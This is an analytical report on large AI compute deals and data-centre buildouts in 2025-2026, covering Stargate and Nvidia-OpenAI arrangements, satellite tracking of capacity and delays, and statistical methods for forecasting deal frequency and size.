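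OpenAI announced Nvidia's replacement investment on February 27 in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The Financial Times had already reported that it would replace the September plan, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped* (2026).

| | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | At least 10 GW | 3 GW for running models and 2 GW for training them |
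| Nvidia's investment | Up to $100 billion, as each gigawatt started | $30 billion, in a funding round |
| First capacity | 1 GW in the second half of 2026 | No date given |
| Price of the computing | Not given | Not given |

So OpenAI got half the capacity, 5 GW, and 30% of the money. The money is more certain than before because it no longer depends on each gigawatt starting up. The capacity is vaguer, because OpenAI referred only to "the use of" it and didn't name an owner or a site.

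In June, Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) gave autumn as the expected delivery time for OpenAI's Vera Rubin systems, and in August NVIDIA reported that the chips were in full production. Neither report shows that a gigawatt of capacity is running, and the original deadline is less than four weeks away.

Nvidia and OpenAI have kept doing business on a very large scale. Nvidia's chips will also fill the first 4.25 GW of OpenAI's Ohio campus, the part that Nvidia has guaranteed. If that capacity is in addition to the 5 GW from February, OpenAI's plans for Nvidia systems again total more than 9 GW, though on a schedule several years later than the letter implied.

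Microsoft's letter of intent with Nscale for the West Virginia campus also ended without a contract. Two failures are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they support the rule that letters of intent don't count.

### What Stargate turned into

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. The best way to judge whether such a plan has succeeded is to look at the contracts and sites that came out of it, because no single contract can show this.

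The largest contract is OpenAI's with Oracle, for 4.5 GW and more than $300 billion. This sum can't be compared directly with Stargate's $500 billion, which was meant to pay for buildings and machines, whereas OpenAI's $300 billion pays Oracle for the use of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of building a data centre and filling it with chips at $44 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, $500 billion would build about 11 GW, and Oracle's 4.5 GW would cost about $198 billion to build.

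| Site | Planned capacity | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | About 1 GW | Partly running by September 2025 |
| Another Texas campus | 1.4 GW | Clearing of land under way in 2026 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Late |
| Wisconsin | Not given | Oracle has had difficulties |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 GW, inside a 5 GW hub | Unknown |
| Norway and Britain | Not given | OpenAI withdrew in April 2026 |

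ServerNews attributes the delay at Project Jupiter to gas supplies. Tech Jack Solutions cites satellite evidence of clearing on six of the ten plots planned for the 1.4 GW Texas campus. The same page reports disputes between Stargate's partners, but this claim deserves little weight because the page wrongly describes the whole programme as an OpenAI and Microsoft project in Texas.

OpenAI has since turned to other arrangements. It is leasing the Ohio campus directly from SB Energy. In Georgia, it plans to lead the design and financing of a 3.2 GW data centre itself, hoping to build faster and more cheaply, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. The Georgia project should cost at least $30 billion, excluding chips. Neither site is due to open before 2028, so any growth in Stargate's capacity during 2027 must come mainly from the older sites.

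### How outsiders check delivery

Companies rarely publish how much of a site is running. Outsiders can estimate it anyway, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is large and stands outdoors. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database, works roughly like this:

1. Researchers find chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and measure them.
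2. From the amount of cooling, they estimate how much power the whole site can draw.
3. They compare the estimate with permits and with what the companies have disclosed.
4. They divide by about 1.3 to get the power of the computing equipment alone.
5. They estimate the computing performance from the type of chip.

The images show what a site could run, but a finished building may still be waiting for chips or a grid connection. They can't show which customer is using the computers, so only company statements can link a site to a particular deal.

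The hub covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing power when it opened in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and about 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In mid-November it listed 76 sites in operation and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). A project that never breaks ground is unlikely to enter the database, so the 79% of listed sites in operation is not the share of announced projects that companies finish.

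Abilene is the best site for comparing what was planned with what has been observed. Two buildings there looked fully operational to Epoch AI in an image from September 26, 2025. Epoch AI used construction progress and permits to forecast that the site would reach 1 GW of total power in July 2026. Stargate's running capacity at Abilene is therefore probably between the capacity of those two buildings and 1 GW. Even the full gigawatt, or about 0.77 GW of computing equipment, would be only 7% of what $500 billion could build.

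In a more recent case, IREN promised Microsoft four data centres at its Texas campus, with about 200 megawatts of computing equipment in total. Microsoft accepted the first in August 2026, after an equipment shortage delayed it. A satellite image from October 21 showed the fourth without backup generators or cooling, so it may well not be ready by the end of the year. If the four are equal in size, Microsoft accepted about 50 megawatts in August and may have to wait until 2027 for the last 50.

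The forecast for Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has been more accurate. Epoch AI expected it to become the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, and still ranked it as the world's largest in November 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. It also notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model privately, so the public can't check it.

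### Late capacity and its causes

In late October 2026, Microsoft cut its forecast of capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said some contracts for rented chips had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft counts some rentals as capital spending once they begin, so a late supplier can lower that year's figure even if Microsoft wants as many chips as before.

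Microsoft didn't name the suppliers whose deliveries were delayed. The research firm Aterio, whose analysis Business Insider used, pointed to IREN and Nebius. IREN's Texas site may take weeks or months longer after a schedule change, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). IREN earned $200 million from AI cloud services in its latest quarter, or $800 million a year at that rate, and has delayed its target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*).

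Some of the delays are turning into cancellations. In October Microsoft pulled out of a British data centre project with Nscale, as Wheatley reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). Microsoft is now reviewing projects with all three neoclouds and dropping some that it considers risky.

Cancelled leases don't necessarily mean that Microsoft will buy less capacity. In February 2025, TD Cowen analysts found that Microsoft was cancelling leases for a substantial amount of US data center capacity (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). Within nine months, Microsoft had signed new contracts with Nebius, IREN and Lambda.

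Estimates of delay rates depend on what counts as a real project. SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, judged that about 40% of American AI data centres due in 2026 would probably be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* notes that the companies deny this. ServerNews reports that 30% to 50% of 2026 capacity may slip into 2027 or later. It also cites the investment bank Jefferies, which found that by mid-year builders had started only half of the sites due to open by December.

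SemiAnalysis rejects the popular claim that half of 2026's capacity is late. It says people who make this claim treat unfounded gigawatt announcements as real projects and misunderstand construction schedules. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that there are delays, and it flagged some at Nebius's New Jersey site. It predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, which matches what CoreWeave has told investors to expect.

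SynMax and SemiAnalysis disagree less than they seem to. SynMax's *Datacenter delays are a $3 billion earnings problem* measures progress against the opening date in a company's guidance to investors or in an industry database, and it warns that timing becomes guesswork where nobody has cleared any land. For projects with a real site and a stated date, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of a delay of more than three months, though perhaps a little high given SemiAnalysis's objections. The risk must be higher for deals that have only been announced. Both firms sell this kind of data, so each has an interest in showing that other methods are worse.

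Power is the most common cause in the cases above. At the New Jersey site, the developer DataOne couldn't get permits for the generators it had chosen, so it switched to fuel cells, whose approval was then delayed too. Regulators also fined it $1 million for running generators without permission. Late power also led Microsoft to cut its agreement with Nscale. More money may not solve this quickly. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, forecasts that American data centres will leave the country 19 GW short of electrical capacity by 2035, even if many of them burn gas on site.

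Construction problems include shortages of workers, materials and electrical equipment, as well as local opposition. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped.

None of the reports on these late sites specifically mentions a chip shortage, so chips are harder to blame at the moment. Nvidia has warned that it could instead be left with unsold stock if customers don't have buildings and electricity ready, because it orders parts more than a year ahead, often under contracts it can't cancel. Its yearly release of a new generation adds to this risk, since a customer whose building is late may prefer to wait for the newer chip.

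Credit matters most for the neoclouds. In October 2026 Nebius took a 364-day loan from the bank Citi while the market for riskier company bonds waited for the American elections, according to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A data centre takes many years to pay for itself, so Nebius will have to replace the loan long before then. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported that investors were worried that month about how much debt these companies carry. Late delivery makes the problem worse because interest is due even if customers have not started paying. Even Meta paid 7.5% on bonds for a Texas data centre in the summer, half a percentage point more than for a similar project in Louisiana. But Epoch AI, based on its study of Anthropic, thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading laboratories.

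### Forecasting announcements and forecasting capacity

Forecasting announcements requires a count of how often companies sign deals, while forecasting running capacity requires the dates that suppliers have already promised and the share of suppliers that miss them. New deals have little effect on running capacity in the short term, because the sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. At that pace, a site started in January 2027 would reach 1 GW between early 2028 and the summer of 2030.

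The number of announced deals can rise in a year when less capacity arrives, because a buyer whose supplier is late may sign with another supplier to fill the gap.

Delays also affect a single site much more than a yearly total. If a site due on March 31 has a 40% risk of slipping by more than three months, it has about a 60% chance of opening by June 30. Capacity that slips out of one year's total usually arrives in the next. If suppliers promised 6 GW for 2026 and 10 GW for 2027, and the same share of each slipped by one year, the late 2026 capacity would replace more than half of what 2027 lost.

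| Share that slips | On time in 2027 | Late from 2026 | Total arriving in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 GW | 0 GW | 10 GW |
| 30% | 7 GW | 1.8 GW | 8.8 GW |
| 50% | 5 GW | 3 GW | 8 GW |

Even if half of all capacity is a year late, the total falls by only a fifth. The loss would be larger if suppliers cancelled the late projects or if delays became more common each year. Whether late projects are eventually finished therefore affects the total more than exactly how many are late.

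## How is a record of past deals turned into a probability?

A forecast of announcements starts with a count of past deals, and the count above still omits one. Nebius signed a $27 billion contract with Meta in March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Signs $27 Billion AI Infrastructure Deal with Meta*. The contract fits within the Meta deals on AIStockWire's ledger that had no matching row. Including it brings the list to 25 deals of at least $10 billion, six of them worth at least $100 billion. In the twelve months to December 5, 2026, there were 14 deals of at least $10 billion, three of them worth at least $100 billion.

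### Deals that arrive at a steady rate

The simplest model is a Poisson process. It assumes that deals arrive at a constant average rate, written λ, and that one deal does not affect when the next one comes.

The formula follows from cutting a period of length t into m short slices. The chance of a deal in any one slice is about λt/m, so the chance of no deal in any of them is (1 − λt/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt). Therefore

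chance of at least one deal = 1 − exp(−λt).

The last twelve months give a rate of 14 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.17 deals a month at $10 billion and 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 a month at $100 billion. For a $100 billion deal in the next three months, λt is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The chance of no such deal is exp(−0.75) ≈ 0.47, so the chance of at least one is about 53%.

| Horizon | At least one deal of $10 billion or more | At least one deal of $100 billion or more |
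| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 42% | 11% |
| Three months | 97% | 53% |
| One year | Over 99.9% | 95% |

At the lower threshold, for periods longer than a few weeks, it is more useful to ask how many deals will happen than whether at least one will. The chance of exactly k deals is exp(−λt) × (λt)^k ÷ k!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With 3.5 deals expected in three months, the chance of five or more is about 27%.

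The last $100 billion deal on the list was in April, but in this model the gap since then doesn't make another one more likely in December. The gap is only evidence that the rate may be lower than it was.

### Uncertainty about the rate

Three deals in a year could easily come from a true rate of half or twice 0.25 a month, and the calculation above ignores this. The usual remedy is to replace the single rate with a probability distribution over possible rates. A gamma distribution is convenient because its two parameters have a simple reading: a prior of (a, b) is like having already seen a deals in b months. After n real deals in T months, the distribution becomes (a + n, b + T). Averaging exp(−λt) over all the possible rates gives

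chance of no deal in time t = ((b + T) ÷ (b + T + t))^(a + n).

Someone with no earlier information would set b to zero, but the choice of a is less obvious. One approach goes back to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2) after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that this rule fails for events spread over time because the result depends on how long a trial is. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, it puts the same chance at 52%.

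Their solution starts from a gamma prior that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or years, which means a = 0 and b = 0. That prior gives no usable answer when there have been no events, so they always add one imaginary event, which raises a to 1. Kerman, in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes a = 1/3 instead and notes that the prior has the most influence when there are few events.

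| Method | $10 billion, three months | $100 billion, two weeks | $100 billion, three months | $100 billion, one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rate | 97% | 11% | 53% | 95% |
| a = 0 | 96% | 11% | 49% | 88% |
| a = 1/3 | 96% | 12% | 52% | 90% |
| a = 1 | 96% | 14% | 59% | 94% |

The prior hardly matters with 14 deals, but with three it changes the three-month forecast by ten percentage points. The calculations below use a = 1 except where a fixed rate is given. This choice tilts the forecast towards more deals, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

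The choice of prior also accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty. With a = 1, the true rate of $100 billion deals has a 90% chance of lying between 0.11 and 0.65 a month. The three-month probability would be 29% if the rate were at the bottom of that range and 86% if it were at the top. For $10 billion deals, the corresponding probabilities are closer together, at 90% and 99.6%.

Individual judgements about what to count have a similar effect. Dropping OpenAI's expansion with Amazon, a borderline case, lowers the three-month forecast from 59% to 49%. Adding OpenAI's Ohio lease at its estimated value raises the forecast from 59% to 67%.

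The formula also assumes that the forecaster fixed the period before looking at the deals. If the period starts with the first known deal, that deal was certain to be in it and adds no information about the rate, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out of the count. There have been six $100 billion deals in the 14.8 months starting with the Oracle report of September 10, 2025. Leaving out the first lowers the exponent from seven to six and the three-month probability from 73% to 67%.

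### Has the rate been constant?

With the two additions to the list, the counts for the seven full quarters from January 2025 through September 2026 are 1, 0, 4, 6, 4, 4 and 5. If the rate was constant, their variance divided by their mean should again be close to one.

| Quarters included | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to Q3 2026 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 2025 to Q3 2026 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
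| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The data rule out a constant rate over the whole period. A Poisson process with a constant rate would produce a variance-to-mean ratio of at least 3.2 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tries. The jump in mid-2025 explains the excess variance, which disappears when the earlier quarters are excluded.

Since that jump, the counts have varied less from quarter to quarter than they usually would by chance. A ratio of 0.2 or less would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The evenness is probably luck, helped by choosing the starting quarter after seeing the data. The current quarter fits the pattern less well, with one deal by December 5, compared with the three that a rate of 4.6 a quarter would have produced on average.

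### Clustering

A high variance can also come from clustering, where one deal makes another more likely soon after. This is plausible because a laboratory that sees a rival secure capacity may hurry to do the same, and a supplier with new money can take on a new customer. For example, Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius within days of the Meta contract.

Statisticians describe this pattern with a self-exciting process. Mohler (2014), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, cites models of this kind for civilian deaths in Iraq. A simple version for deals is

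rate now = μ + k × Σ exp(−s),

where μ is the background rate, s is the number of months since each past deal, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them. Each deal raises the rate by k at first, and the effect fades over a month or two. On average a deal directly triggers k further deals, so the long-run rate is μ ÷ (1 − k).

Suppose μ is 0.8 a month and k is 0.3, which gives a long-run rate of 1.14 a month, close to the recent rate. The chance of a $10 billion deal within two weeks would be 31% after a long period without deals and 38% just after a deal. Even fairly strong clustering would change a short forecast by only a few percentage points, and a one-year forecast by even less.

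The counts show no sign of clustering that strong. With k at 0.3, the variance over long periods would be about twice the mean, while the quarters since mid-2025 have a variance far below it. The list has only one priced deal of $10 billion or more from May 2026, although Digital Applied (2026) describes that month as a wave of deals dominated by compute contracts. It makes sense to use the plain Poisson model until there is better evidence for clustering, and to treat several contracts revealed by one filing as a single news event.

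### All the data, the last year, or a trend

A changing rate is a bigger problem than clustering, because we then have to choose which past deals to use. The next table compares three choices. The trend assumes that the rate grows by a constant percentage each quarter, and is fitted to the quarterly counts since the start of 2025, including the unfinished quarter. All three choices treat the fitted rate as exact.

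| Data used | $10 billion: rate now, per month | $10 billion: two weeks | $10 billion: three months | $100 billion: three months | $100 billion: one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything since January 2023 | 0.53 | 22% | 80% | 32% | 78% |
| Last twelve months | 1.17 | 42% | 97% | 53% | 95% |
| Fitted trend | 1.68 | 54% | Over 99% | 64% | 99% |

Using all the deals since 2023 implies about six deals of $10 billion or more in the coming year, compared with 14 in the past year. That choice is right only if you think the 2023 market is as likely to return as the present one is to continue.

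The trend has the opposite weakness. At its growth rate of 13% a quarter, it predicts about 26 deals in the next year. But the 95% range for that rate runs from −6% to +36%, so the counts are consistent with no growth. Nearly all of the apparent growth comes from the first half of 2025 having almost no deals. If the fit uses only data through the end of September, it gives 24% growth and predicts an average of more than five deals between October 1 and December 5. There was only one, a result with a probability of about 3% under that fit.

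The best default is the rate over the last twelve months, because that period excludes the jump and using it doesn't project the jump forward. Using it still means assuming that next year's rate will resemble last year's. The gamma formula doesn't account for changes in the rate, so long forecasts should have somewhat wider ranges than it gives.

### Adding the size of a deal

A forecaster can combine the rate of all deals with the distribution of their sizes. If deals arrive at rate λ, and a fraction S(x) of them are worth at least x, then deals worth at least x arrive at rate λS(x). The chance of at least one in time t is

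1 − exp(−λS(x)t).

This works as long as size and timing are independent. Neither has to follow a particular curve.

The model question set out earlier is whether a deal of at least $30 billion will happen in the first half of 2027. The power law fitted to the deal sizes implies that 44% of deals are that large, and the lognormal implies 54%. At 1.17 deals a month, that means an average of 3.1 or 3.8 such deals in six months, and a 96% or 98% probability of at least one. Counting these deals directly gives a similar probability. There were ten in the last twelve months, so with a = 1 the probability is 1 − (12 ÷ 18)^11, or 99%. Using the whole period since 2023 instead gives 85%.

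With that many deals above the threshold, the direct count is better because it doesn't depend on a curve. The curves, which draw on the 19 smaller deals as well as the six very large ones, become more useful when fewer deals exceed the threshold. At $100 billion, they imply 0.19 to 0.21 deals a month and a three-month probability of 43% to 47%, somewhat below the 53% from a direct count of three deals.

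A forecaster can combine the two estimates by using the curve as the prior. If the forecaster trusts the curve's rate of 0.2 deals a month about as much as ten months of observation, then a = 2 and b = 10. Adding the three real deals in twelve months gives a three-month probability of 1 − (22 ÷ 25)^5, or 47%.

The size and timing of deals may not be fully independent. Anthropic's deals since July suggest that it prefers to spread its purchases over many suppliers. If so, its deals could be frequent but only a small share of them very large, and the formula would overstate the chance of a $100 billion deal.

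### A deal larger than any so far

The largest deal on the list is OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, so no past case can supply a base rate for a larger one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, faced the same problem with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The attacks in New York killed 2,749 people by the figure they used, more than five times as many as the next largest event in their data. They asked how likely at least one event of that size had been, given 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Their method has five steps:

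1. Remove the largest event from the data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the remaining events, allowing repeats.
3. Fit a curve to the large events in that sample.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance of at least one event as large as the one removed.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.

The repeats show how much the answer depends on which events happened to be in the data. Clauset and Woodard also ran the procedure with several curves, because they couldn't tell from the data which one was right.

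| Curve | Estimated chance | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

They reported a range of 11% to 35% rather than averaging the curves, because an average could hide the disagreement between them and look more precise than it is. All the estimates were high enough to show that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

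The same check, without the resampling, can be done for Oracle's contract. With the contract removed and the curves refitted, the chance of at least one $300 billion deal among the 25 is about 80% with the power law and about a third with the lognormal. So the contract was not an outlier either, and another of that size would not be very surprising.

To forecast attacks, Clauset and Woodard combined each curve with three assumptions about how often deadly attacks would happen. At about 400 a year, the curves gave a 4% to 12% chance of another attack as large as the one in New York within a decade. The chance was 19% to 46% at 2,000 a year and 64% to 94% at 10,000, so the rate mattered as much as the curve. Here is the same layout for compute deals over the next twelve months, with rates taken roughly from the three methods above.

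| Deals of $10 billion or more in the year | Above $300 billion: lognormal | Above $300 billion: power law | Above $1 trillion: lognormal | Above $1 trillion: power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17% | 38% | 2% | 18% |
| 14 | 35% | 68% | 4% | 37% |
| 26 | 56% | 88% | 7% | 58% |

At the current rate, the forecast chance of a record deal within a year is 35% to 68%, depending on the fitted curve. This range is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in each curve. The 68% comes from a power law with an exponent of 0.74, but the exponent's 90% range is about 0.49 to 0.99. That uncertainty alone widens the power law's forecast to between 38% and 93%.

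A single forecast should be close to the lognormal's estimate. The power law gives a 37% chance of a trillion-dollar contract, which is hard to believe given the limits on laboratories' revenue described earlier. If its probabilities are too high at $1 trillion, they probably start to be too high at smaller sizes. The counting rules also make a record less likely, because an enlarged contract counts only for the amount added.

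*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises a more basic objection, criticising predictions about rare events that use "only previous history". *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Clauset and Woodard, 2014) replies that the sizes of terrorist attacks worldwide follow a strikingly regular pattern, so the frequency of smaller attacks may allow accurate estimates for the largest attacks.

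That reply is weaker for compute deals. Clauset and Woodard had forty years of data, and they found a similar risk when they used only the years before 2001. The compute record covers little more than a year of heavy buying. In tests on artificial data, their estimates were only a few percent off with about 100 events or more, but the compute record has only 25 deals. Their method is still a good model for reporting such a forecast, because it gives the estimate from each curve under each assumed rate, so the reader can see how much the estimates differ.

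### Why a named pair is much less likely

Many forecasting questions name both companies, such as "Will Anthropic and Microsoft sign a new deal worth at least $10 billion by March?" The rate of deals across the whole market is far too high for such a question, because it counts deals between all possible pairs of companies.

Starting from the pair's own history creates a different problem, because it overestimates the chance of a deal between companies that haven't signed one recently. If two companies signed nothing in the last twelve months, the formula with a = 1 gives them a 20% chance of a deal in the next three. Four buyers and twelve suppliers make 48 pairs, and applying the formula to all of them implies 12 deals in three months, more than three times the 3.5 expected from the whole market. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* explains that the rule typically overestimates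 unprecedented events because it starts by giving the event a 50% chance in the first time step. It suggests using a lower starting probability, taken from similar cases or common sense.

Dividing the market's rate among buyers, and then each buyer's rate among its pairs, avoids the problem because the pairs' rates always add up to the market's rate. The steps for Anthropic and Microsoft are as follows.

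1. The market rate is 14 deals in twelve months, or 1.17 a month.
2. Anthropic was the buyer in 9 of the 14, so its rate is 0.75 a month.
3. Microsoft was the supplier in one of Anthropic's 11 deals since August 2025. To leave room for new partners, add half an imaginary deal for each of twelve plausible suppliers. Microsoft's share becomes (1 + 0.5) ÷ (11 + 6), or about 9%.
4. The pair's rate is 0.75 × 0.09, or about 0.07 a month.

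| Deal of $10 billion or more | Rate per month | Chance in three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any buyer and supplier | 1.17 | 97% |
| Anthropic and any supplier | 0.75 | 89% |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | 0.15 | 37% |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.07 | 18% |
| Anthropic and Oracle | 0.02 | 6% |

The buyer's share in the second step has to be its share of the number of deals. AIStockWire's ledger gives OpenAI 47% of the market by value, but OpenAI signed only two of the last 14 deals. Using its share of value would more than triple its rate, from 0.17 to 0.55 deals a month.

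The Information's tally allows a rough check on Anthropic's rate. It lists contracts worth $517 billion over 11 months, or $47 billion a month. Anthropic's deals on the list average $49 billion, which implies a little under one deal a month. That is somewhat above 0.75 deals a month, as expected if the tally includes contracts that the list doesn't.

Adding half an imaginary deal for each supplier is a judgement, and it matters most for a pair with no past deals. Adding a whole deal instead raises the chance for Anthropic and Oracle from 6% to 9%. A single uncertain event matters more for a pair with a short history. If Anthropic signed its $13.5 billion increase with Microsoft in one step, the pair has two past deals instead of one, and its three-month probability rises from 18% to 29%.

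### Testing the forecasts on July to November 2026

A back-test applies a method to old data and compares its forecasts with what happened next. This one uses only prices that were public by June 30, 2026, so it leaves out Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom, which had no price until October. In the twelve months to June 30, there were 17 deals of at least $10 billion, of which ten were at least $30 billion and five were at least $100 billion.

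Each of the 15 forecasts gives the probability that at least one new deal reaches one of the three thresholds in one month from July to November. For every month, the twelve-month method with a = 1 gives 1 − (12 ÷ 13)^18 = 76% at $10 billion, 59% at $30 billion and 38% at $100 billion.

| Month | $10 billion or more | $30 billion or more | $100 billion or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Yes | No | No |
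| August | Yes | Yes | No |
| September | Yes | Yes | No |
| October | Yes | Yes | No |
| November | No | No | No |

The Brier score measures how close such forecasts came to what happened. Each forecast's score is the square of the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 76% scores (0.76 − 1)² = 0.06 if a deal happens and 0.76² = 0.58 if none does. The final score is the average across all forecasts. Zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by giving a probability they don't believe.

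The all-data method applies the same formula to the 42 months from January 2023, and the trend method fits constant growth to the six quarters from the start of 2025.

| Method | $10 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion | All 15 forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last twelve months | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Fitted trend | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| All data since 2023 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
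| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The twelve-month method did best overall. At $10 billion and $30 billion, it scored almost as well as the best possible unchanging forecast, because its forecasts of 76% and 59% were close to the actual frequencies of 80% and 60%. Its expected total of 7.5 deals was also close to the six recorded.

All the methods gave too high a probability for $100 billion deals. The all-data method did best on them only because its forecast was the lowest, at 13%. The twelve-month method gave a 12% chance of five months without such a deal, so the absence of one isn't strong evidence against that method.

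The result depends heavily on how the questions divide up the time. If there had been only one question per threshold, covering all five months, the twelve-month method would have given nearly 100% at $10 billion, 98% at $30 billion and 88% at $100 billion. The $100 billion forecast would have been wrong and scored 0.77, and the average of the three scores would have been 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

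One undisclosed rent could reverse that result. In August OpenAI leased the Ohio campus that Deutscher described. If the rent had been public and above $100 billion, the five-month forecast of 88% would have been right and scored 0.02 instead of 0.77. The monthly score for the same threshold would have worsened slightly, from 0.15 to 0.19, because the forecast for August gave only a 38% chance of such a deal.

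Five months is too short to confidently distinguish 0.18 from 0.22, especially because a single large deal can settle three of the 15 questions at once. The lead over the all-data method is more believable because it comes from the jump in mid-2025, which is clear in the quarterly counts. A stricter test would fix the window, the prior and the questions in advance, then score forecasts for the coming months.

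## What evidence should move a forecast away from the base rate?

News should change a forecast only if it appears more often before a deal than at other times. Even then, good news can hardly raise the chance that some deal of $10 billion or more will become public within three months, which is already about 97% based on the past year's record. News can change forecasts about a named pair of companies, or about deals above $100 billion, much more.

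### Reported talks

A report that two companies are negotiating is the most direct sign of a coming deal, but very few cases are well documented. Meta's talks with Oracle led to a contract about a month after the press reported them, at the reported price of $20 billion.

Anthropic's talks with Meta are less clear. On July 17, 2026, the New York Times, citing three sources, reported that Anthropic might rent about $10 billion of Meta's capacity over two years. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) says that Anthropic had raised the idea in June and wanted the right to cancel early. The talks were early and could still fail. The list of deals up to December 5 has no such contract, although the companies could have signed one without announcing it.

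| Companies | Talks became public | Reported size | Result by December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta and Oracle | September 2025 | About $20 billion | Confirmed in October 2025 at $20 billion |
| Google and Nscale | – | – | Ended without a deal |
| Anthropic and Meta | July 2026 | About $10 billion | No known signing |
| Anthropic and Nscale, second contract | October 2026 | About $45 billion | No known signing |

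The second Nscale contract is too recent to judge. If we count Anthropic and Meta as a failure after almost five months, we have one success in three cases. Laplace's rule then gives an estimate of (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 40%, with a 90% range of 10% to 75% under the same assumptions. If Anthropic and Meta signed in secret, the estimate rises to 60%.

The true rate may be lower than 40%, because successful talks are easier to trace. Companies usually announce signed contracts but seldom announce that talks have ended. The letters of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI and between Microsoft and Nscale also failed to produce the planned contracts. Including them with the talks gives one success in five and lowers the estimate to 29%.

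Talks can also lead to a deal of a different size than first discussed. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus shrank from as much as $250 billion in early talks to $105 billion. A guarantee isn't a compute deal, but the terms of a compute deal can change in the same way. A change in size matters most when the reported figure is close to the question's threshold. If Anthropic and Meta signed for $9.5 billion, a question about a $10 billion deal would resolve "no" even though the newspaper's sources were right about the talks.

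For questions about the whole market, adding the full chance of the reported deal to the base rate would count part of that chance twice, because some of the past deals in the base rate also began as reported talks.

### Revenue and compute budgets

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled between February and the end of September. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

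A laboratory's large budget is weaker evidence of new deals than it looks, because most of the money pays for contracts it has already signed. OpenAI's known contracts are worth nearly 15 times its 2026 budget, so it could triple its spending again without signing a new one.

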